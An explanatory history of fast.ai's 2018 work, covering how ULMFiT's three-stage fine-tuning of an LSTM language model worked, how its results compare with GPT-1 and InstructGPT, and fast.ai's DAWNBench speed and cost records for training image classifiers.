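# fast.ai's ULMFiT and DAWNBench results of 2018 and their place in AI history

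## How text models were built before 2018, and how ULMFiT works

fast.ai is a small, self-funded group that teaches deep learning, does research on it and writes software for it. Jeremy Howard, a former president of the data-science competition site Kaggle and founder of the medical AI company Enlitic, announced the group in *Launching fast.ai* (2016); Rachel Thomas is its other founder. In 2018 Howard and Sebastian Ruder, then a doctoral researcher in Ireland, published ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning), a method for training a neural network to sort texts into categories, and in the same year fast.ai set speed records for training image classifiers.

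### Training, language models and ImageNet

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by means of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a program runs an example through the layers, measures how far the output lies from the right answer (the loss), and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the loss would rise. It then moves each weight a little the other way:

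new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. For most tasks, the right answers are labels that people write by hand, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, and collecting them is slow and expensive.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. It needs no labels, because the word that actually comes next is the correct answer. After "I ate a hot", the network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If the next word is "dog", the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability for "dog". This is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for 0.9. Before 2018 many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward. At each word an LSTM computes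 "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the result to pass on.

By then, researchers who worked on images had largely stopped training models from scratch. They had ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest that used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, labelled by crowd workers. An engineer could copy a network trained on the contest's roughly 1.28 million training images, replace its last layer and train the result on a much smaller set of, say, medical scans. This reuse is called transfer learning. The general training beforehand is pre-training, and the further training on the new task is fine-tuning. Layers that the engineer holds fixed during fine-tuning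 are frozen.

The practice had good evidence behind it. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) used the outputs of a network trained on ImageNet categories for scene recognition, fine-grained recognition and other visual classification tasks, and beat systems that specialists had tuned for each task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured the effect layer by layer. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, trained a network on one half, and copied its first few layers into a new network for the other half. The two lowest layers, which respond to things like edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Higher layers did worse when frozen, partly because they had specialised in the old categories. But when the copied layers continued training, the new network beat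 one trained only on the new categories by 1.6% on average. ULMFiT likewise treats a network's lower layers as general and its higher layers as specific to the task.

### What text researchers carried over

Most researchers working with text transferred far less. Methods such as Google's word2vec turned each word into a vector, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of raw text. These vectors filled the lowest layer of a new network, and every layer above it started with random weights. A word also had the same vector in every context, so "hot" had the same vector in "hot dog" and "hot weather".

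McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, added context to word vectors. They trained an LSTM to translate English into German on up to 7 million sentence pairs, then ran each new text through the half that reads English. This produced 600 numbers for each word, based on the words around it. They called these context vectors CoVe and appended them to the ordinary 300-number word vectors. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, replaced translation with language modelling, which can use any text in a single language. For their system, ELMo, they pre-trained a forward and a backward language model on about 30 million sentences, then fed a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs into the network for each task.

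Both methods use the pre-trained network to supply fixed features. McCann and colleagues did not fine-tune theirs at all. Peters and colleagues froze their language model before training the task network, although in most cases they had first trained it further on text from the task's field, which is similar to ULMFiT's second stage. With either method, someone still had to design the task network and train it from scratch. Howard and Ruder (2018) raised this objection to both methods in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*.

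Fine-tuning the whole network was the obvious alternative, but it had a poor reputation. In *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* (2016), Mou, Meng and colleagues trained an LSTM to judge the sentiment of film reviews and transferred it to other tasks. On a smaller set of film reviews, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.4%. On classifying questions by the type of answer required, such as a number or a place, transferring and fine-tuning the hidden layers gave 90.4%, slightly below the 90.8% of a network without transfer. With those layers frozen, accuracy fell to 55.6%. Only the word vectors helped across unrelated tasks. A network trained only to tell praise from complaint is unlikely to retain what a question is about. Mou and colleagues pre-trained on labelled tasks, as they stated, and did not test a language model as the starting point, but many readers took the results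 as a verdict on fine-tuning for text in general.

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pre-trained LSTMs either to predict the next word or to read a text and reproduce it (a sequence autoencoder), then fine-tuned all the weights on the task. On IMDb, a standard set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled training examples and 50,000 unlabelled ones, next-word pre-training cut the error rate from 13.5% to 7.64%. On the much smaller Rotten Tomatoes set, the error rate rose from 20.3% to 21.7% with next-word pre-training, but fell to 16.7% when the autoencoder was pre-trained on 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon. Howard and Ruder wrote that the method needed millions of documents from the task's own field. That is fair for Rotten Tomatoes but too harsh for IMDb, where Dai and Le used only IMDb's own reviews. The more important difference from ULMFiT is that Dai and Le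 pre-trained on reviews to classify reviews, and did not try a general corpus.

### Why Howard expected it to work

Howard has explained his reasoning several times, including in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, a March 2026 interview with Tim Scarfe. There he asks what a model would need to finish a sentence about a bill that the US president vetoed in 1956. It would need the president's name, which depends on the idea that there are presidents, and that in turn depends on the ideas of leaders, groups with hierarchies, people and finally objects. He thought a network that predicted the next word well across a whole encyclopedia would have to build a "hierarchy of abstractions" somewhere in its layers, and that fine-tuning could then put those abstractions to other uses.

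In an earlier podcast interview, Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning*, Howard traced the idea further back, to his university course in cognitive science and to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Howard wondered whether a large enough network trained on enough text could do what the room does. His friends in language processing told him it would definitely not work, because language was much more complicated than vision. After Howard showed the method in a fast.ai course, Ruder wrote to him and offered to turn it into a paper. Howard did most of the work on the algorithm, and Ruder did most of the experiments and the writing.

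These are recollections from years later, by someone with a stake in the story, but a document from the time supports the main point. *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models* (2018), Howard and Ruder's post presenting ULMFiT to lay readers, already argues that predicting the next word well takes a lot of world knowledge and a grasp of grammar. Howard and Ruder did not establish whether their small network really formed a hierarchy of abstractions. They tested how well it classified texts, which it might have done with much shallower knowledge, and in the paper they called for more study of what a pre-trained language model captures.

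### Stage one: pre-training on Wikipedia

Howard started from the AWD-LSTM, a language model that Merity, Keskar and Socher built from an ordinary LSTM (*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, 2017). It represents each word as a vector of 400 numbers and has three LSTM layers. The first two have 1,150 units each, and the last outputs 400 numbers to match the word vectors. The whole model has about 24 million weights, according to the Latent Space interview.

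The AWD-LSTM's strength was its regularisation, meaning measures against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The main measure is dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Merity, Keskar and Socher applied it nearly everywhere, dropping whole words, parts of the layers' outputs and, as "weight-dropped" in the name indicates, half of the weights that carry the LSTM's state from one word to the next. Howard preferred to keep the model flexible and regularise it as much as the data required, rather than shrink the network.

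For text, Howard used WikiText-103, which Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) had assembled in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* from Wikipedia articles rated "Good" or "Featured". The training part holds 28,475 articles and 103 million words. The articles are whole and in order, so a model can learn long-range connections from them, which it could not do from some other large collections whose sentences had been shuffled. Howard recalls rebuilding the dataset because the existing version replaced rare words with a marker for "unknown".

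Howard recalled in 2026 that pre-training took about eight hours, overnight, on a single gaming graphics processor (GPU) at the University of San Francisco. The second stage then took about an hour and the classifier a few minutes. These times are for his first trial. The published experiments may well have taken longer, since the paper gives 50 epochs as a good default for training the classifier. Pre-training takes the most computation, but one group can do it once and others can reuse the result. Howard and Ruder released their trained weights along with their code.

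### Stage two: next-word training on the task's own text

In the second stage, the model continues learning to predict the next word, but on text from the target task, such as film reviews, which are written differently from Wikipedia. This stage does not use labels, so unlabelled reviews are as useful as labelled ones. Training on new text can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier. Howard and Ruder thought that this and overfitting had held back fine-tuning for text, and they designed two techniques to control how quickly the weights change.

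Discriminative fine-tuning gives each layer its own learning rate. If the lower layers hold general knowledge of the language and the upper layers more specific knowledge, the lower ones should change less. Howard and Ruder choose a rate for the top layer and divide by 2.6 for each step down, a figure they found by trial. With 0.01 at the top, the next layer gets 0.01 / 2.6 = 0.00385 and the one below it 0.00385 / 2.6 = 0.00148. For the same gradient, a weight in the third layer from the top moves about a seventh as far as one in the top layer. (In the experiments they used Adam, a refinement of the simple update rule above that also adapts the step for each weight.)

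Slanted triangular learning rates change the rate over time. It climbs quickly, so that the model soon reaches a suitable region of possible weights, and then falls slowly while the model settles. For step *t* of a total of *T*:

```
cut  = T × cut_frac
p    = t / cut                                        while t < cut
p    = 1 − (t − cut) / (cut × (1/cut_frac − 1))       from then on
rate = maximum × (1 + p × (ratio − 1)) / ratio
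```

Here *cut_frac* is the share of steps during which the rate rises, and *ratio* is the highest rate divided by the lowest. The paper usually sets them to 0.1 and 32, with a highest rate of 0.01. In a run of 1,000 steps, the rate rises for 100 steps and falls for 900. At step 550 the fall is half over, so *p* = 1 − 450/900 = 0.5, and the rate is 0.01 × (1 + 0.5 × 31) / 32, or about 0.00516.

The two techniques work together if each layer follows the same triangle up to its own maximum:

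| Step | *p* | Top layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0003125 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.00516 | 0.00198 | 0.00076 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00385 | 0.00148 |
| 550 | 0.5 | 0.00516 | 0.00198 | 0.00076 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0003125 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 |

These values assume a maximum learning rate of 0.01, which Howard and Ruder used as the base rate for the classifier. They used a lower rate of 0.004 for the language model in stage two.

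Evidence on whether high learning rates do harm was mixed. Mou and colleagues had found that a large learning rate sped up training without damaging transferred knowledge. But when Howard and Ruder fine-tuned a whole classifier in the ordinary way on IMDb, the error on held-out reviews was lowest after the first epoch and then rose. They attributed the rise to both overfitting and forgetting, though the error curve alone does not show how much each contributed.

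### Stage three: the classifier

This stage is the first to use the labels. Howard and Ruder added two new layers on top of the language model. The first reduces the model's output to 50 numbers, and the second turns those into a probability for each category. These two layers are the only parts that start from random weights.

The new layers need a summary of the whole document as input. A review may run to hundreds of words and give its verdict in a few of them, somewhere in the middle, and the LSTM's state after the last word may no longer hold that information. Concat pooling therefore joins three summaries: the final state, the highest value that each number in the state reached anywhere in the text, and the average of each number. Suppose the state had only two numbers and the text three words, with states (0.1, −0.2), (0.9, 0.0) and (0.2, 0.5). The classifier would receive the final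 state (0.2, 0.5), the maximum (0.9, 0.5), which keeps the 0.9 from the middle word, and the average (0.4, 0.1), joined into one list of six numbers. In the real model the state has 400 numbers and the summary 1,200. For a two-way choice, the new layers need 1,200 × 50 + 50 × 2 = 60,100 connecting weights, about a quarter of one per cent of the model, which helps to explain how the model can learn from few labels.

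A long document does not fit into memory all at once during training, so the program cuts it into chunks. It starts each chunk with the LSTM state from the end of the previous one and keeps the states it needs to compute the maximum and the average. Gradients flow back into the chunks whose states contributed to the prediction.

Howard and Ruder considered this the most delicate stage, because training too aggressively wipes out what the language model has learned, while training too gently leads to slow convergence and overfitting. They added gradual unfreezing to the two techniques from stage two. The first epoch trains only the top layer and keeps the rest frozen. Each later epoch unfreezes the next layer down, until the whole network is training. The lowest layers, which hold the most general knowledge, therefore stay unchanged the longest. An earlier method, chain-thaw, also moved through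 the network layer by layer but trained only one layer at a time, whereas ULMFiT keeps training the layers it has already unfrozen. Howard said in 2026 that unfreezing only the last two layers came close to the full result.

The last technique addresses the fact that an LSTM reads from left to right, so its state at any word reflects only the text up to that point. Howard and Ruder pre-trained a second language model on text in reverse order, trained it through the same stages, and averaged the two classifiers' outputs. If the forward model gives a review a 0.6 probability of being positive and the backward model gives it 0.9, the combined probability is 0.75.

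They tuned these settings on IMDb alone and, apart from the number of epochs, kept nearly all of them the same for every task. They called the method "universal" largely because it used one architecture and one training procedure for texts ranging from single questions to reviews several paragraphs long.

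## What ULMFiT's tests showed, and its part in the rise of GPT models

Howard and Ruder tested ULMFiT on six public datasets on which other researchers had already reported results. IMDb and two versions of a Yelp dataset hold reviews to sort by sentiment, AG News and DBpedia hold texts to sort by topic, and TREC-6 holds short factual questions to sort by the type of answer they call for. ULMFiT had a lower error rate than every system they compared it with:

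| Dataset | Categories | Training examples | Best earlier error | ULMFiT error | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 2 | 25,000 | 5.9% | 4.6% | 22% |
| Yelp, two-way | 2 | 560,000 | 2.64% | 2.16% | 18% |
| Yelp, five-way | 5 | 650,000 | 30.58% | 29.98% | 2% |
| AG News | 4 | 120,000 | 6.57% | 5.01% | 24% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 560,000 | 0.84% | 0.80% | 5% |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 5,500 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 8% |

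Howard and Ruder wrote in their abstract that ULMFiT reduced error by 18–24% "on the majority of datasets", but only three of the six fall in that range. They acknowledged that the gain on TREC-6 was not statistically significant. Its test set has 500 questions, so the difference between error rates of 3.9% and 3.6% is one or two questions.

ULMFiT's IMDb result attracted the most attention. Dai and Le had reached an error rate of 7.64% in 2015, and McCann and colleagues 8.2% in 2017. ULMFiT's 4.6% came from averaging the predictions of a forward and a backward model. A single model had an error rate of 5.30%, so more than half of the improvement on the previous best result came from adding the second model.

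Howard and Ruder also wrote that they had pre-trained on over a hundred times less data than McCann and colleagues. They seem to have compared a count of Wikipedia articles with a count of sentence pairs. If McCann and colleagues' 7 million English sentences averaged 20 words each, they held 140 million words, not much more than the 103 million in WikiText-103.

### Training with 100 labels

The best-known claim about ULMFiT, that it learns as much from 100 labelled examples as an ordinary network learns from 10,000, holds for only one dataset under one condition.

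Howard and Ruder held out a tenth of the training data as a validation set to measure error, then trained classifiers on increasingly large portions of the rest. In one version of the test, the language model trained only on the text of the labelled examples. With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many for IMDb and 20 times as many for AG News. In the other version, the language model also trained on unlabelled text from the dataset (50,000 reviews for IMDb and 100,000 articles for AG News). The ratios then rose to 100 for IMDb and 50 for AG News. On TREC-6, ULMFiT also did much better than training from scratch, but the extra text made little difference because the questions are few and short.

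The abstract gives the factor of 100 without mentioning the unlabelled reviews, but the post for lay readers, *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models*, does mention them. Unlabelled text of the right kind is often easy to get. For example, a company that wants to sort its customer emails has plenty of emails but few labels.

The test favoured ULMFiT in two other ways. It compared ULMFiT with a network that had no pre-training, which is a weak baseline when there are only 100 examples. Tuning the settings on IMDb also used a validation set of about 2,500 labelled reviews, which someone with 100 labels would not have. The AG News result is better evidence on this point.

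### Which parts of the method mattered

An ablation is a test in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it does. Howard and Ruder ran ablations on three datasets, using forward models only. These are some of the validation error rates, in per cent:

| Version | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ULMFiT | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |
| No pre-training on Wikipedia | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
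| No next-word training on the task's text | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| Language model without dropout | 5.98 | 7.41 | 5.76 |
| Classifier fine-tuned in the ordinary way | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Classifier trained from scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |

On IMDb and AG News, training on Wikipedia mattered less than the second stage, training on the task's own text. Leaving out Wikipedia raised the IMDb error by 0.63 points, while leaving out the second stage raised it by 1.99. The opposite was true on TREC-6, where the error nearly doubled without Wikipedia because a few thousand short questions are not enough to learn English from.

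These figures are relevant to a disagreement between Howard's later account and the paper. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard said that earlier researchers, including Dai, had missed the key point, pre-training on a general corpus. In 2018, he and Ruder had written that fine-tuning language models was held back by "our lack of knowledge of how to train them effectively", not by the idea itself.

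For IMDb, the paper's explanation fits better. Without pretraining on Wikipedia, ULMFiT had an error of 5.63%, against Dai and Le's 7.64% on the same reviews. Pretraining lowered it to 5.00%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from other changes, such as a better regularised LSTM and more careful fine-tuning, though the comparison is rough because Dai and Le's figure is a test error and the other two are validation errors. With pretraining but ordinary fine-tuning of the classifier, the error was 6.87%, worse than with careful fine-tuning and no pretraining. On TREC-6, pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning did better, with an error of 6.86% against 10.67% for careful fine-tuning alone. Howard's account is right for small datasets, where transfer learning is most useful, but it does not explain the record on IMDb.

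The ablations provide less evidence about each fine-tuning technique. Gradual unfreezing alone gave the same error as ordinary fine-tuning on TREC-6 and AG News, and 6.37% instead of 6.87% on IMDb. Adding slanted triangular learning rates lowered the IMDb error to 5.04%, and then adding discriminative learning rates lowered it only to 5.00%. Howard and Ruder did not test the two learning-rate techniques on the classifier without gradual unfreezing, so their results cannot show whether the complete method needed it. Some of the differences are also tiny. TREC-6's validation set has about 550 questions, so one question changes the error by 0.18 percentage points.

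### GPT-1

Howard and Ruder first posted their paper in January 2018 under the method's original name, FitLaM, and renamed the method ULMFiT before the release in May. In June, OpenAI published the model now known as GPT-1. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* and named Dai and Le's method and ULMFiT as the closest work to their own.

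The main change in GPT-1 was its transformer architecture. At each position in a text, a transformer scores how relevant each earlier position is, then averages the information at those positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It can therefore use information from an earlier word in one step, whereas an LSTM must carry that information forward in its memory. GPT-1 has 12 such layers and about 117 million parameters, nearly five times as many as ULMFiT, and processes up to 512 word-pieces at a time. Radford and colleagues pre-trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books.

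Fine-tuning was simpler than in ULMFiT. They added one new layer and trained the whole network at once, usually for three epochs, with a learning rate that rose briefly and then fell in a straight line. There was no separate stage for the task's text. Instead, the network continued to predict words while it learned the labels, and training maximised

log-probability of the correct labels + 0.5 × log-probability of the task's text

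They also adapted one network to tasks that involve several texts. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, the program joins the two into a single text, with a marker between them. For a multiple-choice question, it joins the passage and question to each answer in turn, scores each combination, and converts the scores into probabilities. Howard and Ruder had expected such tasks to need new ways to pre-train and fine-tune.

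GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. It raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5% at choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on questions from English exams in Chinese schools. On RTE, a small dataset of 2,490 sentence pairs, it scored 56.0%, below the 61.7% of an earlier LSTM system. Radford and colleagues used none of ULMFiT's six datasets, so the two papers do not show which method was better at ordinary text classification.

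Their own ablations cover eight tasks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete GPT-1 | 74.7 |
| Without next-word training during fine-tuning | 75.0 |
| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 59.9 |

Pre-training raised the transformer's score by 14.8 points, while replacing the LSTM with a transformer added 5.6. A pre-trained LSTM beat a transformer without pre-training by more than 9 points. On these tasks, pre-training, which GPT-1 and ULMFiT both used, therefore mattered more than GPT-1's switch from an LSTM to a transformer.

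Radford and colleagues argued that LSTMs had restricted the earlier methods to short-range predictions, but the LSTM they tested differed from ULMFiT. It had one layer of 2,048 units instead of ULMFiT's three layers, and they trained it in their own framework, without ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing or its second, backward model. The eight tasks mostly use single sentences or pairs of sentences, so the results provide little evidence about long-range connections. On the one sentiment task, the LSTM scored 90.5% and the transformer 91.3%. The gaps were much wider on judging grammar and comparing sentences.

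In the GPT-1 paper, Radford and colleagues counted ULMFiT among methods that used "intricate learning schemes", and cited these as one sign that nobody had settled how best to transfer a language model. But in the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote that techniques like ULMFiT's would probably improve GPT-1 substantially.

OpenAI also reported that pre-training GPT-1 took a month on eight GPUs, or about 5,760 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor used for one hour). At 12 trillion operations per second for each GPU and about a third of that speed in practice, this comes to 0.96 petaflop-days, where a petaflop-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Howard recalls that ULMFiT's first pre-training run took eight hours on one GPU. GPT-1 took about 720 times as many GPU-hours, or 360 times if ULMFiT's backward model took another eight hours. Both ratios depend on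 Howard's memory and ignore differences between the processors. Still, GPT-1 needed only one eight-GPU machine, and OpenAI noted that this left plenty of room to scale up.

### Was ULMFiT the first large language model?

Howard has called ULMFiT the first large language model, or one of the first two. The term has no agreed definition, and different models count as the first under different definitions.

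Dai and Le have the better claim to being first, by more than two years, if the method only requires pre-training a network to predict words and then fine-tuning all of it. Howard holds that the model must also start from a general corpus, and by that standard ULMFiT preceded GPT-1 by five months. If a single model must handle many kinds of task, GPT-1 has the better claim, because Howard and Ruder had tested only classification.

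Size is a poor way to decide what counts as a large language model, because ULMFiT's 24 million weights and GPT-1's 117 million are both tiny by later standards. A more meaningful requirement is zero-shot ability, the ability to do a task without any training on it. GPT-1 had some. OpenAI added the word "very" after a film review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next, which produced the right verdict about 80% of the time. GPT-2 went much further, and people who think of a large language model as something they can simply ask would start the history with it. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 answer questions about documents, and it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 training examples available.

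Howard rejects that criterion. He told Latent Space that enthusiasm for zero-shot results after GPT came out had led the field backwards for years, because researchers lost interest in fine-tuning. His complaint has some merit, since the companies behind today's chatbots train their models extensively after pre-training. But zero-shot ability also lets people use one model for tasks its makers never planned for. ULMFiT did not offer that, because it needed a new classifier for every task.

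ULMFiT's influence on GPT-1 is better documented than the claim that it was first. When Radford announced GPT-1 in June 2018, he named CoVe, ELMo and ULMFiT as inspirations, in a post that a host read out in the Latent Space interview. Howard recalled there that Radford had told a *New York Times* reporter he had been fairly sure pre-training on a large general corpus would not work, until he read the ULMFiT paper. In 2018, OpenAI described a different starting point, its "sentiment neuron" work of the year before, in which a language model trained on product reviews had learned to track sentiment. Howard and Ruder had also cited that work as evidence that language models learn useful things. Both accounts can be true, but the sources from 2018 support only the more modest one, in which ULMFiT was one of several influences.

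### Did ChatGPT follow ULMFiT's three steps?

Howard makes a second claim about ULMFiT's legacy. In a 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, he told a commenter called Al-Khwarizmi that the model behind the first ChatGPT had used ULMFiT's three steps. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way as its earlier model InstructGPT, so the two methods can be set side by side:

| Step | ULMFiT | InstructGPT |
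|---|---|---|
| General next-word training | Wikipedia articles | A much larger collection, mostly from the web |
| Next-word training on narrower text | Unlabelled text from the task | Answers that people wrote to sample requests |
| Training on people's judgements | A classifier, which is the finished product | A reward model, which learns which answers people prefer |
| Reinforcement learning | None | The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly |

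The first two steps correspond fairly well, although InstructGPT's second step needs people to write example answers. The third step is also similar in form, since OpenAI replaced the language model's last layer and trained the result on human judgements. ULMFiT ends with its classifier, but InstructGPT uses its reward model in a final reinforcement learning step, which trains the chatbot to write the answers people prefer and has no counterpart in ULMFiT. In the Latent Space interview, Howard combined the reward model and the reinforcement learning into one step, which makes the match look closer than it is. ULMFiT anticipated only the general order, from broad text to narrower text to human judgements.

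### What became of the techniques

Gradual unfreezing did not last. When Google researchers tried it on their transformer T5 in 2019, it sped up fine-tuning somewhat but gave slightly worse results than training all the layers together. This is consistent with Howard and Ruder's ablations, in which gradual unfreezing alone did little. A learning rate that rises briefly and then falls slowly became common, though ULMFiT was only one of several sources. Howard and Ruder had adapted theirs from Leslie Smith's work.

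ULMFiT's second stage has lasted better. In 2020, Gururangan and colleagues took a transformer already trained on a large general corpus and trained it further to predict words in text from particular fields, such as biomedicine and computer science, before fine-tuning. This helped, and so did further training on the task's own unlabelled text, which is what ULMFiT's second stage does. Developers of large models now often add a phase of "mid-training" on selected material, such as mathematics and code, between pre-training and the final stages. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard compared ULMFiT's three stages to pre-training, mid-training and post-training, although mid-training is meant to improve a general model, while ULMFiT's second stage prepared a model for one task.

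That difference helps to explain why Howard turned against separate stages. "ULMFiT is the wrong approach", he told Latent Space in 2023. He now wanted developers to train on every kind of data they cared about from the start, including instructions, exercises and code, and to shift the mixture gradually towards better and more specific material without dropping any kind entirely. The hosts gave the example of Code Llama, which Meta made by training its Llama 2 model on 500 billion more word-pieces of code. It became much better at programming but worse at other things. Such losses matter more in a general assistant than in a film-review classifier, which doesn't need to remember chemistry. By 2026 Howard was less worried about forgetting, and told Scarfe that careful training could largely avoid it.

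Text classification, the problem ULMFiT was built for, no longer has one standard solution. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) compares several. A general language model can sort texts without being trained for the task, but it is comparatively slow and expensive. Jev, a model released in September 2026 for classification, is faster and cheaper and still handles many different tasks. For a narrow, well-defined problem, Raschka expects a classifier built for that problem to at least match Jev in accuracy, speed and cost. He starts any new problem with a method older than all of these. He counts how often each word occurs in a text, ignoring word order, and gives the counts to logistic regression, a simple statistical method that learns a weight for each word. This approach cannot distinguish "the dog bites the man" from "the man bites the dog", but it is often good enough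 for jobs like filtering spam.

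## How fast.ai trained image classifiers quickly and cheaply in 2018

In April 2018, three months after Howard and Ruder first posted their text paper, fast.ai entered DAWNBench's image classification contest. Stanford's DAWN research project had launched DAWNBench in November 2017 to measure how quickly and cheaply a team could train a model to a fixed accuracy. fast.ai and its students won on both training speed and cost for the smaller of the two image datasets. In August, a follow-up run beat Google's training time on the larger one, ImageNet.

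### The rules

The smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, holds images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as frogs and aeroplanes. A model had to classify 94% of the test images correctly. On ImageNet, the target was 93% top-5 accuracy, meaning the correct label had to be among the model's five best guesses for 93% of the validation images. fast.ai wrote only "93%" in its posts, which makes the target sound harder than it was. A model that just reaches 93% top-5 accuracy ranks the correct label first for about 76% of images.

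Stanford DAWN ranked entries by training time and, separately, by the cost of renting the machines from a public cloud provider. Matei Zaharia, one of the benchmark's creators, told The Verge that the cost figures would help small groups find out whether they needed infrastructure like Google's to compete.

Most earlier benchmarks measured throughput, the number of images a system processes per second. Throughput can mislead, because

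training time = epochs needed × images per epoch / images per second

Time-to-accuracy is the time a system needs to reach a fixed accuracy, so it depends on both how fast the system processes images and how many epochs it needs. Suppose one system processes 5,000 ImageNet images per second but needs 90 epochs, and another processes 4,000 but needs only 30. With 1.28 million images per epoch, the first takes 6.4 hours and the second 2.7.

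A training program usually averages the gradients from a batch of images before it updates the weights. Larger batches keep a GPU busier but mean fewer updates per epoch. Stanford DAWN's *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017) reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which larger batches raised throughput but lowered the final accuracy.

The accuracy target also had to be high. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), Coleman, Kang and colleagues found that models trained with aggressive learning rates could reach 91% or 92% accuracy on ImageNet up to twice as fast, but then never reached 93%.

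### The April results

*DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) reports that the best training time on CIFAR-10 fell from 2 hours 31 minutes to 2 minutes 54 seconds, and the lowest cost from $8.35 to $0.26. fast.ai set both records, in separate runs. The fastest run used eight V100s, NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU at the time, and cost $1.18. The cheapest used one V100 and took 6 minutes 45 seconds.

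On ImageNet, fast.ai had the fastest entry on a single machine and on hardware that the public could rent, but Google won overall. These were some of the main entries:

| Entry | Hardware | Time | Official cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ResNet-50 | Half a TPU Pod | 30m 43s | None listed |
| fast.ai, ResNet-50 | 8 V100s | 2h 57m 28s | $72.40 |
| Intel, ResNet-50 | 128 machines without GPUs | 3h 25m 55s | None listed |
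| Google, AmoebaNet-D | One Cloud TPU | 7h 28m 30s | $49.30 |
| DIUx, ResNet-50 | 8 V100s | 14h 37m 59s | $358.22 |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks, and a Pod is a large cluster of them. Google did not yet rent out Pods. ResNet-50 is a standard image network with 50 layers. DIUx, the Pentagon's innovation unit in Silicon Valley, had entered DAWNBench in January. It rented the same type of Amazon machine as fast.ai, so fast.ai's software and training methods made its training five times as fast.

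Howard disputed the official cost of $72.40, which was based on Amazon's full, on-demand price of about $24.48 an hour for the machine. fast.ai had rented it at the spot price, the discounted rate for spare machines that the provider may take back. Spot prices were about a third of on-demand prices, so Howard put the cost at $25, half that of Google's cheapest entry. In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), he argued that spot prices were quite stable in practice and that Google's equivalent discount did not seem to cover TPUs.

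The $25 figure fairly reflects what the run cost, but the official figure is better for ranking entries because spot prices depend on demand at the time. Even official costs partly reflect the providers' pricing. Ben Johnson, a fast.ai student who entered independently, reached the CIFAR-10 target on one V100 in 5 minutes 41 seconds, faster than fast.ai's cheapest run. His run still cost more, at $0.29, because Amazon charged about $3.06 an hour for the GPU, while fast.ai's provider, Paperspace, charged about $2.30.

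### Super-convergence on CIFAR-10

fast.ai decided to enter only ten days before the deadline, mainly to test an idea from Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory, whose work was also the basis of ULMFiT's slanted triangular learning rates. Smith and Topin (2017), in *Super-Convergence*, described training with one long cycle, in which the learning rate climbs to an unusually high value and then falls to a very low one.

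To find the highest usable learning rate, they raised the rate steadily in a short test and noted where accuracy began to drop. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed high up to a rate of 3, about 30 times the usual value. With the high rate, the network reached 92.4% accuracy after 10,000 updates. The usual method, which holds the rate constant and cuts it in a few steps, peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000 updates.

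Smith and Topin argue that very large steps add noise, which itself limits overfitting. Other measures against overfitting then have to be weaker, or the network learns too little. Smith and Topin also lowered the momentum, the share of earlier updates carried into the next one, while the learning rate was high.

According to Howard, Smith's paper had failed to get into an academic venue, and no major software included the method. Sylvain Gugger, a fast.ai student, implemented it within 24 hours of a class discussion. The leading CIFAR-10 entry at the time took just over an hour with a ResNet-50. fast.ai trained the same type of network to 94% accuracy in about 15 minutes, and an 18-layer version in 10 minutes. Johnson cut the time further by adapting ULMFiT's concat pooling for images.

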